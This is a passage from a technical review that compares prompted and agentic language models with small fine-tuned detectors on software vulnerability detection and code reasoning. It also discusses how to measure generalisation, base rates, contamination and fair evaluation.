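Some of the failures may come from judging one function at a time. The `sizeof` mistake is visible within its function, but CVE-2025-37777, another flaw from the Linux collection, involves two functions in separate files of the kernel's file-sharing server. One of them shut down a network connection and freed the memory that described it, which looks like routine cleanup, but other code could still be using that memory. The fix moves the freeing into the function that counts the remaining users, so it happens only when none are left. A model given only the first function cannot determine that the memory may still be in use.

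Nobody has measured how many VentiVul pairs a human expert could judge from the function alone. Cichoń and Dmitruk looked for usable information by training a simple classifier on the internal activations of 67 open models as the models processed the code. When the two versions of a function were nearly equal in length, the classifier typically ranked the vulnerable one as more suspicious in 78% of pairs. The six models they examined closely did so far less often in their own answers.

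This does not prove that the models had recognised the flaws. Most patches add code, such as a missing check, and the classifier could have learned what such additions look like. When a patch removed code instead, the classifier ranked only about 55% of pairs correctly, close to guessing.

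## Models that reason and see the surrounding program

Most of the prompted models in the vulnerability tests so far were old, had to answer almost immediately or saw only one function at a time, which explains much of their weak performance. Newer models that reason before answering can trace short, unfamiliar programs almost without error. Agents, which are language models that plan their own steps and use tools, have found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. But in a May 2026 test on isolated functions, frontier models still wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the safe ones. There is also little evidence on how they compare with small fine-tuned detectors on the same new code.

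### Tracing programs after a small change

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, tested whether language models work out what a program does or answer from their memory of similar programs. They gave ten models, released between November 2023 and March 2025, a short Python program and an input, and asked for the output. The programs came from three sources:

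- **Common list functions.** GPT-4o wrote 112 programs for tasks such as sorting and searching. The models had probably trained on many programs like these.
- **Random list functions.** The researchers sampled 100 programs from a small language of their own and translated them into Python. So many programs are possible in this language that the models are unlikely to have seen these before.
- **Contest solutions.** These came from the LeetCode website, with 184 problems from before all the models' training cutoffs and 190 from after them.

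The researchers then changed one operator, keyword or number in each program so that it gave a different output. A binary search shows how little text such a change can involve:

```python
def binary_search(lst, value):
    left, right = 0, len(lst) - 1
    while left <= right:          # changed version: left < right
        mid = left + (right - left) // 2
        if lst[mid] == value:
            return mid
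        elif lst[mid] < value:
            left = mid + 1
        else:
            right = mid - 1
    return -1
```

The original returns 2 for `binary_search([1, 3, 5], 5)`, because 5 is at index 2. The changed version exits the loop one iteration early and returns −1. A model that recognises a binary search but doesn't trace the code will answer 2 for both. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues call this kind of mistake a reversion.

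The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except in the reversion column, which gives the percentage of changed programs for which the model predicted the original program's output. The last three models are reasoning models.

| Model | Common functions | Common, changed | Reversion | Random functions | Contest, after cutoff | Contest, after cutoff, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
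| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 34.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 75.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 89.4 | 79.6 |
| QwQ 32B | 100 | 95.7 | 3.0 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 99.9 | 0 | 98.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

DeepSeek-Coder, from 2023, behaved like a pattern matcher. It was right about 92% of the common functions, but when a function was changed slightly, it usually predicted what the original would have done. The reasoning models rarely did this. Size alone cannot explain the improvement, because the reasoning model QwQ has about as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The prompts did not favour the reasoning models either. The reasoning models received only an instruction, while the other models also got worked examples and a request to reason step by step.

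GPT-4o's results also show that recent code can still be familiar to a model. Its accuracy fell only 1.8 points, from 91.2% on contest solutions from before its training cutoff to 89.4% on later ones, but it fell another 9.8 points when the researchers changed the later programs. People keep writing the same patterns, so recognising them can still help a model on a test set of recent code.

In a second experiment, the models saw both versions of a program and chose the one they were more confident about. On common functions, every model chose the original at least 79% of the time. o3-mini did so 97% of the time, although it could predict both versions equally well. The later models still recognise familiar code, but their answers no longer depend on familiarity.

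A program and its changed version resemble a vulnerable function and its patch, since the text is almost identical but the behaviour differs. Finding a flaw is harder than answering these questions, which each concerned a single input to a short program. A security reviewer has to consider every input an attacker might choose, and may also need code from elsewhere in the program.

### Functions that cannot be judged alone

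Some functions have no correct label until the rest of the program is known:

```c
size_t name_length(const struct user *u) {
    return strlen(u->name);
}
```

This function can crash if `u` is a null pointer, so it is safe only in a program where no caller can pass one, for example because every caller checks `u` first. A detector that reads only these three lines must give the same answer for every program that contains them, so it will be wrong about either the safe programs or the flawed ones, even with more parameters or better training.

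*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* examined 151 vulnerable functions from widely used datasets and concluded that nobody could reliably identify any of them without further context. In 40% to 47% of cases, whether a function was vulnerable depended on the arguments callers pass in. Other cases depended on functions defined elsewhere or on type declarations. This standard is strict, because a reader can often see good reason to suspect a flaw without being able to prove it. BenchVul's reviewers accepted many flaws as understandable from one function.

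*VULPO* (2025) gives an example from the Linux kernel, CVE-2025-21982. A driver function calls `devm_kasprintf`, a helper that builds a piece of text, and uses the result without checking it. The call can fail because the helper relies on another function that returns a null pointer when memory runs out, but the driver function does not show this. Qwen3-4B consistently labelled such driver code safe when the prompt contained only the calling function, but it found the missing check once the prompt included the helper's code. A larger model might have learned during pretraining how this helper behaves, but it would not have that advantage with a company's private code.

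*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) argues that adding more code to the prompt is not enough. In one of its examples, a reviewer has to know how the program calls a function, what several wrapper classes mean and what state the query optimiser is in. The relevant code is scattered through a large codebase, so a tool must first select which lines to show the model.

### A test that supplied the called functions

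Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, argued that earlier tests had underestimated language models by leaving out this context. They collected 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from 364 projects and tested 13 models, with 7 to 671 billion parameters, on 400 of the pairs.

Their prompts added the functions that the code under test calls, the functions those call in turn, and the relevant macros, types and global variables. This context averaged about 13,200 tokens, compared with about 1,600 for the code under test. It did not include callers, so it was not enough to decide a case like `name_length`. Instead, comments in the code marked the statements and parameters that might matter, and the prompt told the model to consider only those.

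The scoring also changed, with GPT-4o comparing each model's explanation with the public record of the flaw. A warning counted as correct on vulnerable code only if it identified the real flaw, and as a false alarm on patched code only if it named the flaw that the patch had fixed. If a model warned about something else, it had to set that warning aside and check the code again, up to four times.

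Without context and with ordinary yes-or-no scoring, most models were 50% to 55% accurate. Under the new procedure, DeepSeek-R1 was 67% accurate and got both versions right in 37% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. The result suggests some ability to recognise repairs, but it does not show how much the context helped, because the new procedure also added the marked statements and changed the scoring rules.

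The 25% baseline from coin tosses doesn't quite fit this test either. The test is harder than a yes-or-no question because a model must name the correct flaw, but it is also more lenient because unrelated warnings on patched code don't count as errors.

DeepSeek-R1's main weakness was that it missed vulnerabilities. It and DeepSeek-V3 had precision close to 80%, but the best models found only about half of the vulnerabilities. Performance also varied by vulnerability type. The table gives the best F1 any model achieved on each type.

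| Type of flaw | Pairs tested | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect calculation, such as integer overflow | 50 | 71.3 |
| Poor control of resources, such as reading past a buffer | 50 | 70.0 |
| Poor control flow, such as endless loops | 50 | 68.1 |
| Poor coding practice, such as using a null pointer | 50 | 66.7 |
| Improper access control | 50 | 60.5 |
| Failure to neutralise dangerous input | 50 | 60.5 |
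| Faulty interaction between components | 10 | 55.6 |
| Failure of a protection mechanism | 30 | 52.4 |
| Poor handling of exceptional conditions | 50 | 47.9 |
| Incorrect comparison | 10 | 40.0 |

The models did best on flaws with a fairly fixed pattern. Access control was harder, probably because the code rarely specifies who should be allowed to do what. Two of the low scores come from only ten pairs each, so they mean little, but the weak result on exceptional conditions comes from 50 pairs.

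Li, Xu and colleagues also read some of the false alarms on patched code, including 21 that DeepSeek-R1 raised and DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, did not. DeepSeek-R1 overlooked the patch in two of these. In the other 19, it discussed the patch but wrongly judged it inadequate, and in six of those it first reached the right answer and then changed it. The fine-tuned detectors failed differently, often giving the vulnerable and patched versions the same label because the code looked the same.

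Longer reasoning helped only slightly. When o3-mini used about five times as many tokens, its accuracy rose by less than 5 points. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 eventually became less accurate when the researchers forced it to keep reasoning, although a majority vote among several separate answers usually helped. Cichoń and Dmitruk also found that raising the limit on answer length helped little.

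### Agents on real software

An agent can look for missing context itself by opening other files, following a value from one function to the next, and running the program to test a suspicion. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on such systems up to November 2026 in *SoK*. With the help of AI agents, they searched more than 50,000 sources and rated how much of the work each system did without a person and how many of its results proved valid. Two of the researchers then checked all 128 entries in the resulting timeline.

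In 2024, language models mostly carried out single steps in procedures that people had designed. By October 2025, agents had found, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. The table shows how many of the agents' findings others confirmed.

| System | Date | Findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | May 2025 | 94% |
| XBOW | June 2025 | 72% of 886 closed reports |
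| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings |
| Aikido Attack | About May 2026 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with a published set of tools | October 2026 | 94.5% |

These findings are strong evidence of generalisation, because no training set could have included labels for flaws that nobody had reported. Some of the code that Claude Mythos Preview examined had also been through years of expert review and automated testing.

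There is less evidence on repairs. Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. OpenAI reports that engineers later reversed 0.53% of the fixes from its Defense Factory, a repair system for partner organisations.

The confirmed share measures precision and does not count the flaws a system missed. The ratings also describe the best systems, because Lbath and colleagues credited a system with a level of autonomy only if most of its results proved valid. Ordinary users' reports can be much less accurate. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, confirmed only about 5% of the vulnerability reports they received in 2025.

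Public records are consistent with a large effect but cannot establish its size. From January to October 2026, organisations published 89,749 CVE records, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2% to 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most records mention no tool.

### Flaws that agents miss in code review

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many vulnerabilities agents miss. The researchers traced 265 vulnerabilities in nine C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, to the code changes that introduced them. Eight frontier models, running as agents, then reviewed each change. The models could read the whole project but not its history or the internet, and they had to explain the cause of the vulnerability to get credit.

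The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three in four, and the differences among them could be due to chance. Of the flaws that few other models found, these four caught about half, while the other four caught at most a fifth. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws.

In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A yes-or-no test would have counted these answers as correct. The agents also often wrote nearly the same warning for a change and its repaired version, so the difficulty with patches remains.

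These results have other limits. Every change in the main test contained a vulnerability, and recall does not penalise an agent for extra warnings. The repairs date from January 2025 to June 2026, so some models may have trained on them. Claude Opus 5.5 also served as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts, but both models come from the same company.

### Separating the model from its tools

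An agent's score reflects its tools and instructions as well as its model. To separate these effects, Yang, Yang and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the software around it, using two packages built for security reviews. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered recall by 8.3 points, mostly because the agent more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but cost more and produced more warnings.

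A better procedure can help even without new tools. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 106 code changes that introduced vulnerabilities and 135 that repaired them. The model caught only 9% of the harmful changes when given the change, its message and the surrounding file in a single prompt. Asking it to reason step by step lowered this to 6%.

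They then split the work into stages. The model summarised the code and the purpose of the change, listed possible flaws, rechecked each one and made a decision. It now caught 48% of the harmful changes, and balanced accuracy rose from about 53% to 66%. F1 rose from 16% to 57%, though flagging every change would have scored 61%.

The system saved reports on earlier cases for later use, and the researchers used the true labels to remove the mistaken ones, which could have inflated this result. But balanced accuracy was still 65% without the stage that consulted these reports, so the leaked labels explain little of the gain. The task may still be easier than ordinary code review, because all the harmless changes were security repairs and may have been described that way in their messages.

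*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) compared different set-ups on five running web applications with 118 known flaws. The agents could not see the source code and had to learn from how each application responded. The table gives totals for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Set-up | Flaws found, of 118 |
|---|---|
| Basic instruction and built-in abilities | 17 (14%) |
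| External security tools added | 36 (31%) |
| The same tools with a detailed procedure for each type of flaw | 83 (70%) |
| Detailed procedures, built-in abilities and confirmation by fixed program rules | 68 (58%) |

The paper's summary gives lower shares, 4% to 8% for the first set-up and 10% to 19% for the second, but these figures do not match the paper's counts for the five applications.

Claude Code found 47 more flaws with detailed procedures than without them, using the same tools. The choice of model also mattered, as Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 48 flaws with the same procedures and tools and raised 45 false alarms. The gain from the procedures may be smaller on other software, because the same team built the applications and wrote the procedures.

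The last set-up used the applications' responses as feedback. Fixed rules compared the responses to decide whether a flaw was real, so the model could not report a flaw on its judgement alone. This set-up found 15 fewer flaws than the third, but this kind of check, which a detector that only reads a function lacks, can remove many false alarms.

### False alarms on isolated functions

Dahiya and colleagues also tested the models on 150 single functions in C, Java and Python, 78 of them vulnerable. They had an interest in the outcome, because they developed one of the models, SuperIntel Defense, and their paper argues for specialised models like it. SuperIntel Defense has 80 billion parameters, so it is not a small code model.

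| Model | Vulnerable functions found | Safe functions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense | 84.6% | 9.7% | 87.5% |
| Codex 5.3 | 82.1% | 15.3% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | 27.8% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 36.1% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 43.1% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 45.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 74.4% | 33.3% | 70.5% |

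The paper describes the frontier models' false positive rates as 10% to 50%, but the measured rates range from 15% to 46%. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each labelled 103 of the 150 functions vulnerable. False positives were worst in C, where four of the six frontier models found at least 95% of the vulnerable functions but no more than 58% of their warnings were correct. Since about half of the functions were vulnerable, those models must have flagged most of the C functions.

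Still, all six frontier models did much better than chance overall. On the 2023–2024 flaws, the best of the older prompted models had a balanced accuracy of 62.7%. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the two tests use different code and the frontier models' functions came from a public test set that some models may have trained on. But they suggest that the earlier scores were lower partly because the models were older.

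The evidence for specialisation is weak. SuperIntel Defense raised 7 false alarms and Codex 5.3 raised 11, but with only 72 safe functions, this difference could easily be due to chance. Neither model would be precise enough to use without further checks. If 2% of functions were vulnerable, as in the Linux and Chromium files, only about 10% of Codex's warnings and 15% of SuperIntel's would be correct.

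These false positive rates are consistent with the high share of agents' reports that are confirmed, because an agent can suspect hundreds of functions, test its suspicions against the rest of the program and report only the few that survive.

### Small detectors beside frontier models

Few published tests seem to compare a small fine-tuned detector with a current frontier model on the same new code. *ConceptCoder* (Rahman, Tong and Le, 2026) compares the two approaches on test functions drawn from the same datasets as the small model's training data. A UniXcoder detector with added program analysis scored 66.1 F1 on four common types of flaw, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, prompted zero-shot to reason step by step, scored between 46 and 49. On a broader dataset, UniXcoder scored 53.1 and the prompted models scored 37 to 42. These results are weak evidence about unfamiliar software, but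 they show that training on a dataset's own labels still gives a small model an advantage over newer prompted models on that dataset.

In *Cyber-JEV*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and is larger than the usual small detectors. They tested the models on 7,270 functions from 57 projects absent from the training data. The combined models ranked a random vulnerable function above a random safe one 81.4% of the time, compared with 74.3% for Jev 1.13, a commercial model that gives each function a vulnerability score. Qwen without fine-tuning scored 64.0%, less than the 68.8% from ranking longer functions as riskier.

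Fine-tuning on labelled functions alone reached 80.4%, but that version ranked the vulnerable function above its patch in only 32.8% of pairs. Jev did so in 50.7%, about the same as guessing. To improve this ranking, Zhao and colleagues trained their models to rank each vulnerable function above its patched version and above unchanged functions from the same file. Features shared by the whole file cannot help with that task, so the model is less likely to learn a project's style as a shortcut. This training raised the share of correctly ranked pairs by 15 to 29 percentage points on three sets of real patches.

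*JavaVulBench* (2026) is better designed for comparing the two approaches. It fine-tunes CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder on Java code, prompts large models from outside providers and splits the data by date. The small models are tested on 12,139 samples, all involving vulnerabilities published after their pretraining data ended. Each prompted model gets one F1 score on all its samples and another on vulnerabilities published after its training cutoff, so readers can see whether older, possibly memorised cases raised the score. But the prompted models are tested on only 200 samples, so any accuracy score on them has a margin of error of up to 7 points either way. A direct comparison would also need the small models' scores on the same 200.

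## How to measure the gap fairly

The claim that prompted models cope better with unfamiliar code can mean that they lose less accuracy than fine-tuned models, or that they end up more accurate. In the clone test with new functionalities, they lost less accuracy but were still less accurate than CodeBERT. Comparisons can also mislead when test sets have different base rates, when test code overlaps with training data, or when one approach is tested under worse conditions. Such problems are common. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences and found at least one of nine methodological pitfalls in every paper. The papers discussed only 16% of the pitfalls that affected them.

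### Drops and final scores

CodeBERT and the best prompted model in Kitsios and colleagues' clone test had these F1 scores:

| | Familiar functionalities | New functionalities | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| CodeBERT minus DeepSeek | 25 | 17.5 | 7.5 |

CodeBERT's lead shrank from 25 points to 17.5, and the 7.5 points it lost are the difference between the two drops. This holds for any two models:

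*difference between drops = lead on familiar code − lead on new code*

A model that starts far ahead can lose more points on unseen software and still score higher there. For a team choosing a tool for new code, those final scores are the most useful figure. The drop in a model's score is more useful for judging how far to trust a published benchmark result. The difference between the two models' drops mainly interests researchers studying what fine-tuning does to a model, and it is the hardest figure to interpret.

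The same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by a different number of percentage points depending on where a model starts. Suppose a new test set halves every model's odds of answering correctly. For a model with 95% accuracy, the odds fall from 19:1 to 9.5:1, so accuracy drops 4.5 points to 90.5%. A model with 70% accuracy drops 16.2 points to 53.8%.

Researchers who study image classifiers partly solve this problem by plotting many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data, usually as log-odds, and fitting a line. A model's "effective robustness" is how far its accuracy on new data exceeds what the line predicts from its accuracy on familiar data.

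This measure can overstate a model's robustness if the "familiar" data are not what the model trained on, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared models trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos. Each group looked more robust when the other group's training data served as the familiar data. In another comparison, ImageNet models seemed 3.9 points more robust than their accuracy on a different collection, CIFAR-10, predicted. That figure fell to 0.6 when they took accuracy on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 into account.

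Prompted code models raise the same difficulty. CodeBERT learned BigCloneBench's labelling rule in training, whereas a prompted model starts with a low score on that dataset, so its score has less room to fall on other data. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) uses "reference distribution" instead of "in-distribution" for models that never trained on the comparison data.

The choice of reference can greatly change the measured drop. Kitsios and colleagues' prompted models scored 95 to 99 F1 on OpenJudge, the collection of C exercises. Against that reference, their drop on unseen BigCloneBench functionalities would be 27 to 40 points instead of 2 to 5, although much of that would come from different definitions of a clone.

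### Prompted models as a control for difficulty

A fine-tuned model may also lose accuracy because the new test set is harder for all models. A zero-shot model has not trained on either set's labels, so its drop can be used to estimate the extra difficulty. Suppose a fine-tuned model falls from 80% to 70% and a zero-shot model falls from 65% to 61% on the same two sets. If the new set is harder by the same amount for both, difficulty accounts for 4 of the fine-tuned model's 10 lost points and unfamiliarity for the other 6.

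If the zero-shot control is contaminated, this calculation makes the fine-tuned model look more robust than it is. If memorised answers had added 3 points to the zero-shot model's score on the older set, its true drop would be only 1 point, and unfamiliarity would account for 9 points of the fine-tuned model's 10-point drop.

The gap is also unreliable when a model scores near the maximum or at chance level. A model that gets nearly everything right on both sets may score about the same on each even if one is harder, and a model at chance level has no accuracy above chance to lose. Zibaeirad and Vieira's untuned models scored about the same on older and newer Linux flaws, but they were no better than guessing, so their similar scores do not show that the two sets were equally hard.

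Few published experiments allow this calculation. Li and colleagues' small models scored 5.9 points lower in balanced accuracy on the flaws from 2023 and 2024 than on PrimeVul. The main comparison gives the prompted models' scores only on the newer flaws, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from harder code.

In the clone test, the subtraction would be a mistake. The prompted models judged the same 404 pairs in both conditions, so their drop doesn't measure how difficult the pairs are. CodeBERT's drop of 8.5 points, from 94.0 with a random split to 85.5, needs no such control here because both scores came from the same balanced dataset.

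### Base rates and trivial baselines

Precision depends on the test set as well as the detector. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *t* the true negative rate. The detector correctly flags a share *r × b* of all functions and wrongly flags a share *(1 − t) × (1 − b)*, so:

*precision = r × b / (r × b + (1 − t) × (1 − b))*

PDBERT, the best small model on the 2023–2024 flaws, had a recall of 60.5% and a true negative rate of 82%. At that test's base rate of 2.5%, 1,000 functions include 25 vulnerable ones. PDBERT would flag about 15 of these and about 176 of the 975 others, for a precision of 8%. If half the functions were vulnerable, it would flag about 303 vulnerable functions and 90 others, for a precision of 77%.

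| Base rate | PDBERT's precision | PDBERT's F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 8% | 14% | 5% |
| 10% | 27% | 38% | 18% |
| 50% | 77% | 68% | 67% |

Every row uses the same detector, with a balanced accuracy of 71%. At the lowest base rate, its F1 is nearly three times the F1 from flagging everything, but at the highest the two are almost equal. F1 scores from test sets with different base rates are therefore not comparable, and subtracting one from the other does not show how much performance dropped.

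The formula also shows how low a detector's false positive rate must be for it to be practical. For half of its warnings to be correct at a base rate of 2.5%, PDBERT would have to cut its false positive rate from 18% to about 1.6% without losing recall.

The last column of the table follows from the definition of F1. A program that always answers "vulnerable" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, so:

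*F1 of always answering yes = 2b / (1 + b)*

A program that flags a random share *q* of functions has the same precision but a recall of *q*, so its F1 is *2bq / (b + q)*. This increases with *q*, so flagging everything has the highest expected F1 of any strategy that ignores the code.

Hannan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, report a case in which F1 rose while accuracy stayed at 50%. With a zero-shot prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B labelled almost every function in a balanced PrimeVul sample safe, and its F1 was 0.4%. When the prompt contained 20 examples that the model had previously got wrong, it labelled every function vulnerable, and its F1 rose to 66.7%.

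Pair accuracy exposes this kind of failure. In one table cited by Cichoń and Dmitruk, flagging everything had the highest F1 of any method (67%) but a pair accuracy of zero. LineVul had an F1 of 64% and a pair accuracy of 2%.

Pair accuracy has its own chance baseline. A program that flags each function independently with probability *q* gets a pair right if it flags the vulnerable version and doesn't flag the patched one, which has probability *q × (1 − q)*. This is highest at 25%, when *q* = 0.5, and falls to 16% for a program that flags 80% of functions. Ding and colleagues' random guesser labelled 22.7% of PrimeVul's pairs correctly, which is within normal variation for a few hundred pairs. The baseline is higher if a model sees both versions together, as in *TREAT*, because a model that assumes exactly one is vulnerable will get half the pairs right on average by guessing.

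Subtracting reversed pairs, in which the model flags the patched version and clears the vulnerable one, gives a fairer score. Recall on the pairs is the share labelled correctly plus the share in which the model flags both versions. The false positive rate on patches is the share reversed plus, again, the share in which it flags both. Taking one from the other leaves:

*correct pairs − reversed pairs = recall − false positive rate = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1*

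Guessing gives an expected corrected score of zero, however often the guesser answers "vulnerable". Using the corrected score changes the order of two models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested. Qwen3-8B got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 but also reversed far more, so its corrected score is 9.5, compared with 15.8 for Opus. These scores correspond to balanced accuracies of about 55% and 58%.

### What each control leaves open

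Researchers use several controls to keep test code unfamiliar. Each one blocks a particular kind of leak:

| Control | What it prevents | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate projects for training and testing | Learning one project's names and habits | Libraries copied from project to project; public projects in a model's pretraining data |
| Split by date | Training on a repair and then testing on the older, flawed version | The same projects and authors on both sides |
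| Removal of duplicates | Answering from an identical training example | Near copies, such as code with renamed variables |
| Test code newer than every training cutoff | Memorised reports and repairs | Old code in which someone has only now found a flaw; wrong cutoff dates |
| Memorisation probes | Verbatim recall that would otherwise go unnoticed | Knowledge that a model uses but does not recite |

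Evertz and colleagues measured how much leaked test data can raise a model's score. They fine-tuned CodeT5+ on three vulnerability datasets, then repeated the training with part of the labelled test set added to the training data. A leak of 20% raised F1 by 8 to 11 points, which is as large as CodeBERT's whole drop on new clone functionalities. The gain grew almost in proportion to the leak. Unlabelled code in pretraining data probably has a smaller effect because it does not contain the answers.

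Some types of flaw are more common in some years, so splitting a dataset by date can give the training and test data different mixes of flaws. To keep the mixes similar, Li and colleagues sorted PrimeVul's functions by date within each type of flaw and used the oldest 80% of each type for training. They then confirmed that no repaired function in the training set had its flawed version in the test set, and that similar repairs from one commit were not split between the two sets. But each type of flaw has its own dividing date, so some training functions can be newer than test functions of another type. A single date for the whole dataset would better simulate how a team would use the detector.

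A test set newer than the models can still be biased if researchers choose which flaws to include after seeing results. To avoid this when building VentiVul, Lu and Lagaisse set the number of flaws for Linux and Chromium in advance. They then went through the public records in order of disclosure and kept every flaw that met their written criteria until they reached that number.

Training cutoffs are often uncertain. Qwen3's developers did not publish an exact cutoff, so Zibaeirad and Vieira inferred from its April 2025 release that its training data ended between late 2024 and early 2025. They treat vulnerabilities from 2025 as new to all the models they test, but Qwen3 may have trained on some of them. Leaving several months between the latest possible cutoff and the first test sample would be safer.

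Probes can test directly for memorised text. Evertz and colleagues gave seven language models the project name, the commit identifier and the first half of the developer's message for 100 PrimeVul commits, and asked for the rest. They ran a similar test with 100 functions. No model completed any message or function, even when matching 75% of the words counted as success. They also found no trace of the projects in the web crawls used to train GPT-3, and concluded that the models were unlikely to have trained on this material.

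That conclusion is probably too strong. Developers of code models often copy repositories directly from GitHub, so a project missing from a web crawl may still be in the training data. A model can also learn from a text without being able to reproduce it word for word. The probes are good evidence that the models were not reproducing PrimeVul from memory, but weaker evidence that they had never trained on it.

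A useful second check is to compare a model's scores on flaws published before and after its cutoff. Memorised answers would raise the earlier score, so a large fall after the cutoff is a possible sign of leakage, not of its absence, as Evertz and colleagues write that it may be. Newer flaws may also be harder. To separate the two causes, researchers can test two models with different cutoffs on the same functions. If the model with the later cutoff has an extra advantage only on flaws published between the two dates, contamination is the most likely reason.

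### Equal conditions for both approaches

Researchers should test both approaches on the same samples. They often test prompted models on a small subset to save money, and older detectors only on functions short enough to fit their input limits. Scores can then differ because one subset is easier.

The models should also read the same code in at least one version of the test. Evertz and colleagues found that 65% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions are longer than 512 tokens, the usual limit for small models, and 43% are longer than 1,024. The faulty line in CVE-2014-2669, for example, comes after the first 512 tokens, so a small model with that limit would have to judge the function without seeing it. A study can limit every model to the same 512 tokens to compare them on equal input, then let each read up to its own limit to compare them as they would be used. Reporting both scores shows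 how much of a large model's advantage comes from reading more code.

Prompted models need enough tokens to work through the code before they answer. Li and colleagues limited answers to 10 tokens, enough for "Yes" or "No" and little else. A fair test would set a high token limit and report how often models reach it.

Researchers should choose prompts on validation data, because picking the best of several on the test set tends to inflate the score. If eight prompts are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about 1.4 standard errors above the true value. In Li and colleagues' test, which had 646 vulnerable functions, this inflation is at most about 1.5 points, far too little to explain PDBERT's lead of 8.5 points over GPT-4o mini. In a test with 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions, it could be 5 points.

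The same rule applies to fine-tuned models, which change throughout training. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, saved copies of language models during fine-tuning on English sentence tasks and compared ways of choosing among them. Choosing the copy that scored best on familiar data gave good results on unfamiliar data only for the largest models, while choosing by score on unfamiliar data could give good results for smaller models too. For one model, 50 unfamiliar examples were enough to identify the good copies. A team with 50 labelled functions from its own software should therefore use them to choose a copy, but for a fair comparison it must also use the same 50 to choose prompts for the prompted models.

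Cut-offs for issuing a warning need similar care. A fine-tuned detector gives a probability, and its user can choose how high it must be to flag a function. For a prompted model that answers "Yes" or "No", researchers can often get a similar score by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two words, as Mosbach and colleagues did. If those probabilities aren't available, they can repeat the question and use the share of "Yes" answers. They can then choose a cut-off for each model on validation data, for example one that flags 5% of safe functions.

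Reading the probabilities also removes the problem of unusable answers. Where that is impossible, unusable answers should count as errors, since a tool that gives no verdict has not helped. The share of usable answers should be reported beside the score. A model that answers a third of the prompts and gets half of those right by guessing would have an accuracy of about 17%, which looks worse than guessing mostly because the other prompts went unanswered.

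Results also vary with the examples in the prompt. On 76 Python functions, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 76% with a zero-shot prompt to 89% when Hannan and colleagues added labelled functions similar to the one under test. On 90 functions in C and C++, the same method raised accuracy only from 53% to 57%. They ran GPT-5 mini once per setting, and the Python gain was ten more correct answers. Mosbach and colleagues used ten random sets of examples and, for most tasks, three prompt wordings, which shows much better how widely results vary.

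A model can also change while its name stays the same. In a test of hate-speech detection, Evertz and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4 caught 82% of hateful posts and another caught 41%. Of the 72 papers they reviewed, 53 did not give enough detail to identify the exact model.

Confidence intervals should accompany every score. For balanced accuracy, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

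*margin = 1.96 × ½ × √( r(1 − r) / number of vulnerable samples + t(1 − t) / number of safe samples )*

PDBERT's margin of error on the newer flaws is 1.9 points. Nearly all of it comes from the 646 vulnerable functions, so testing more safe functions would hardly reduce it. The difference between two drops in score combines the errors of four scores, so if each has a margin of 2 points and the errors are independent, the difference has a margin of 4. Kitsios and colleagues calculated that they needed 404 pairs to compare two prompts, and a comparison of drops would need more.

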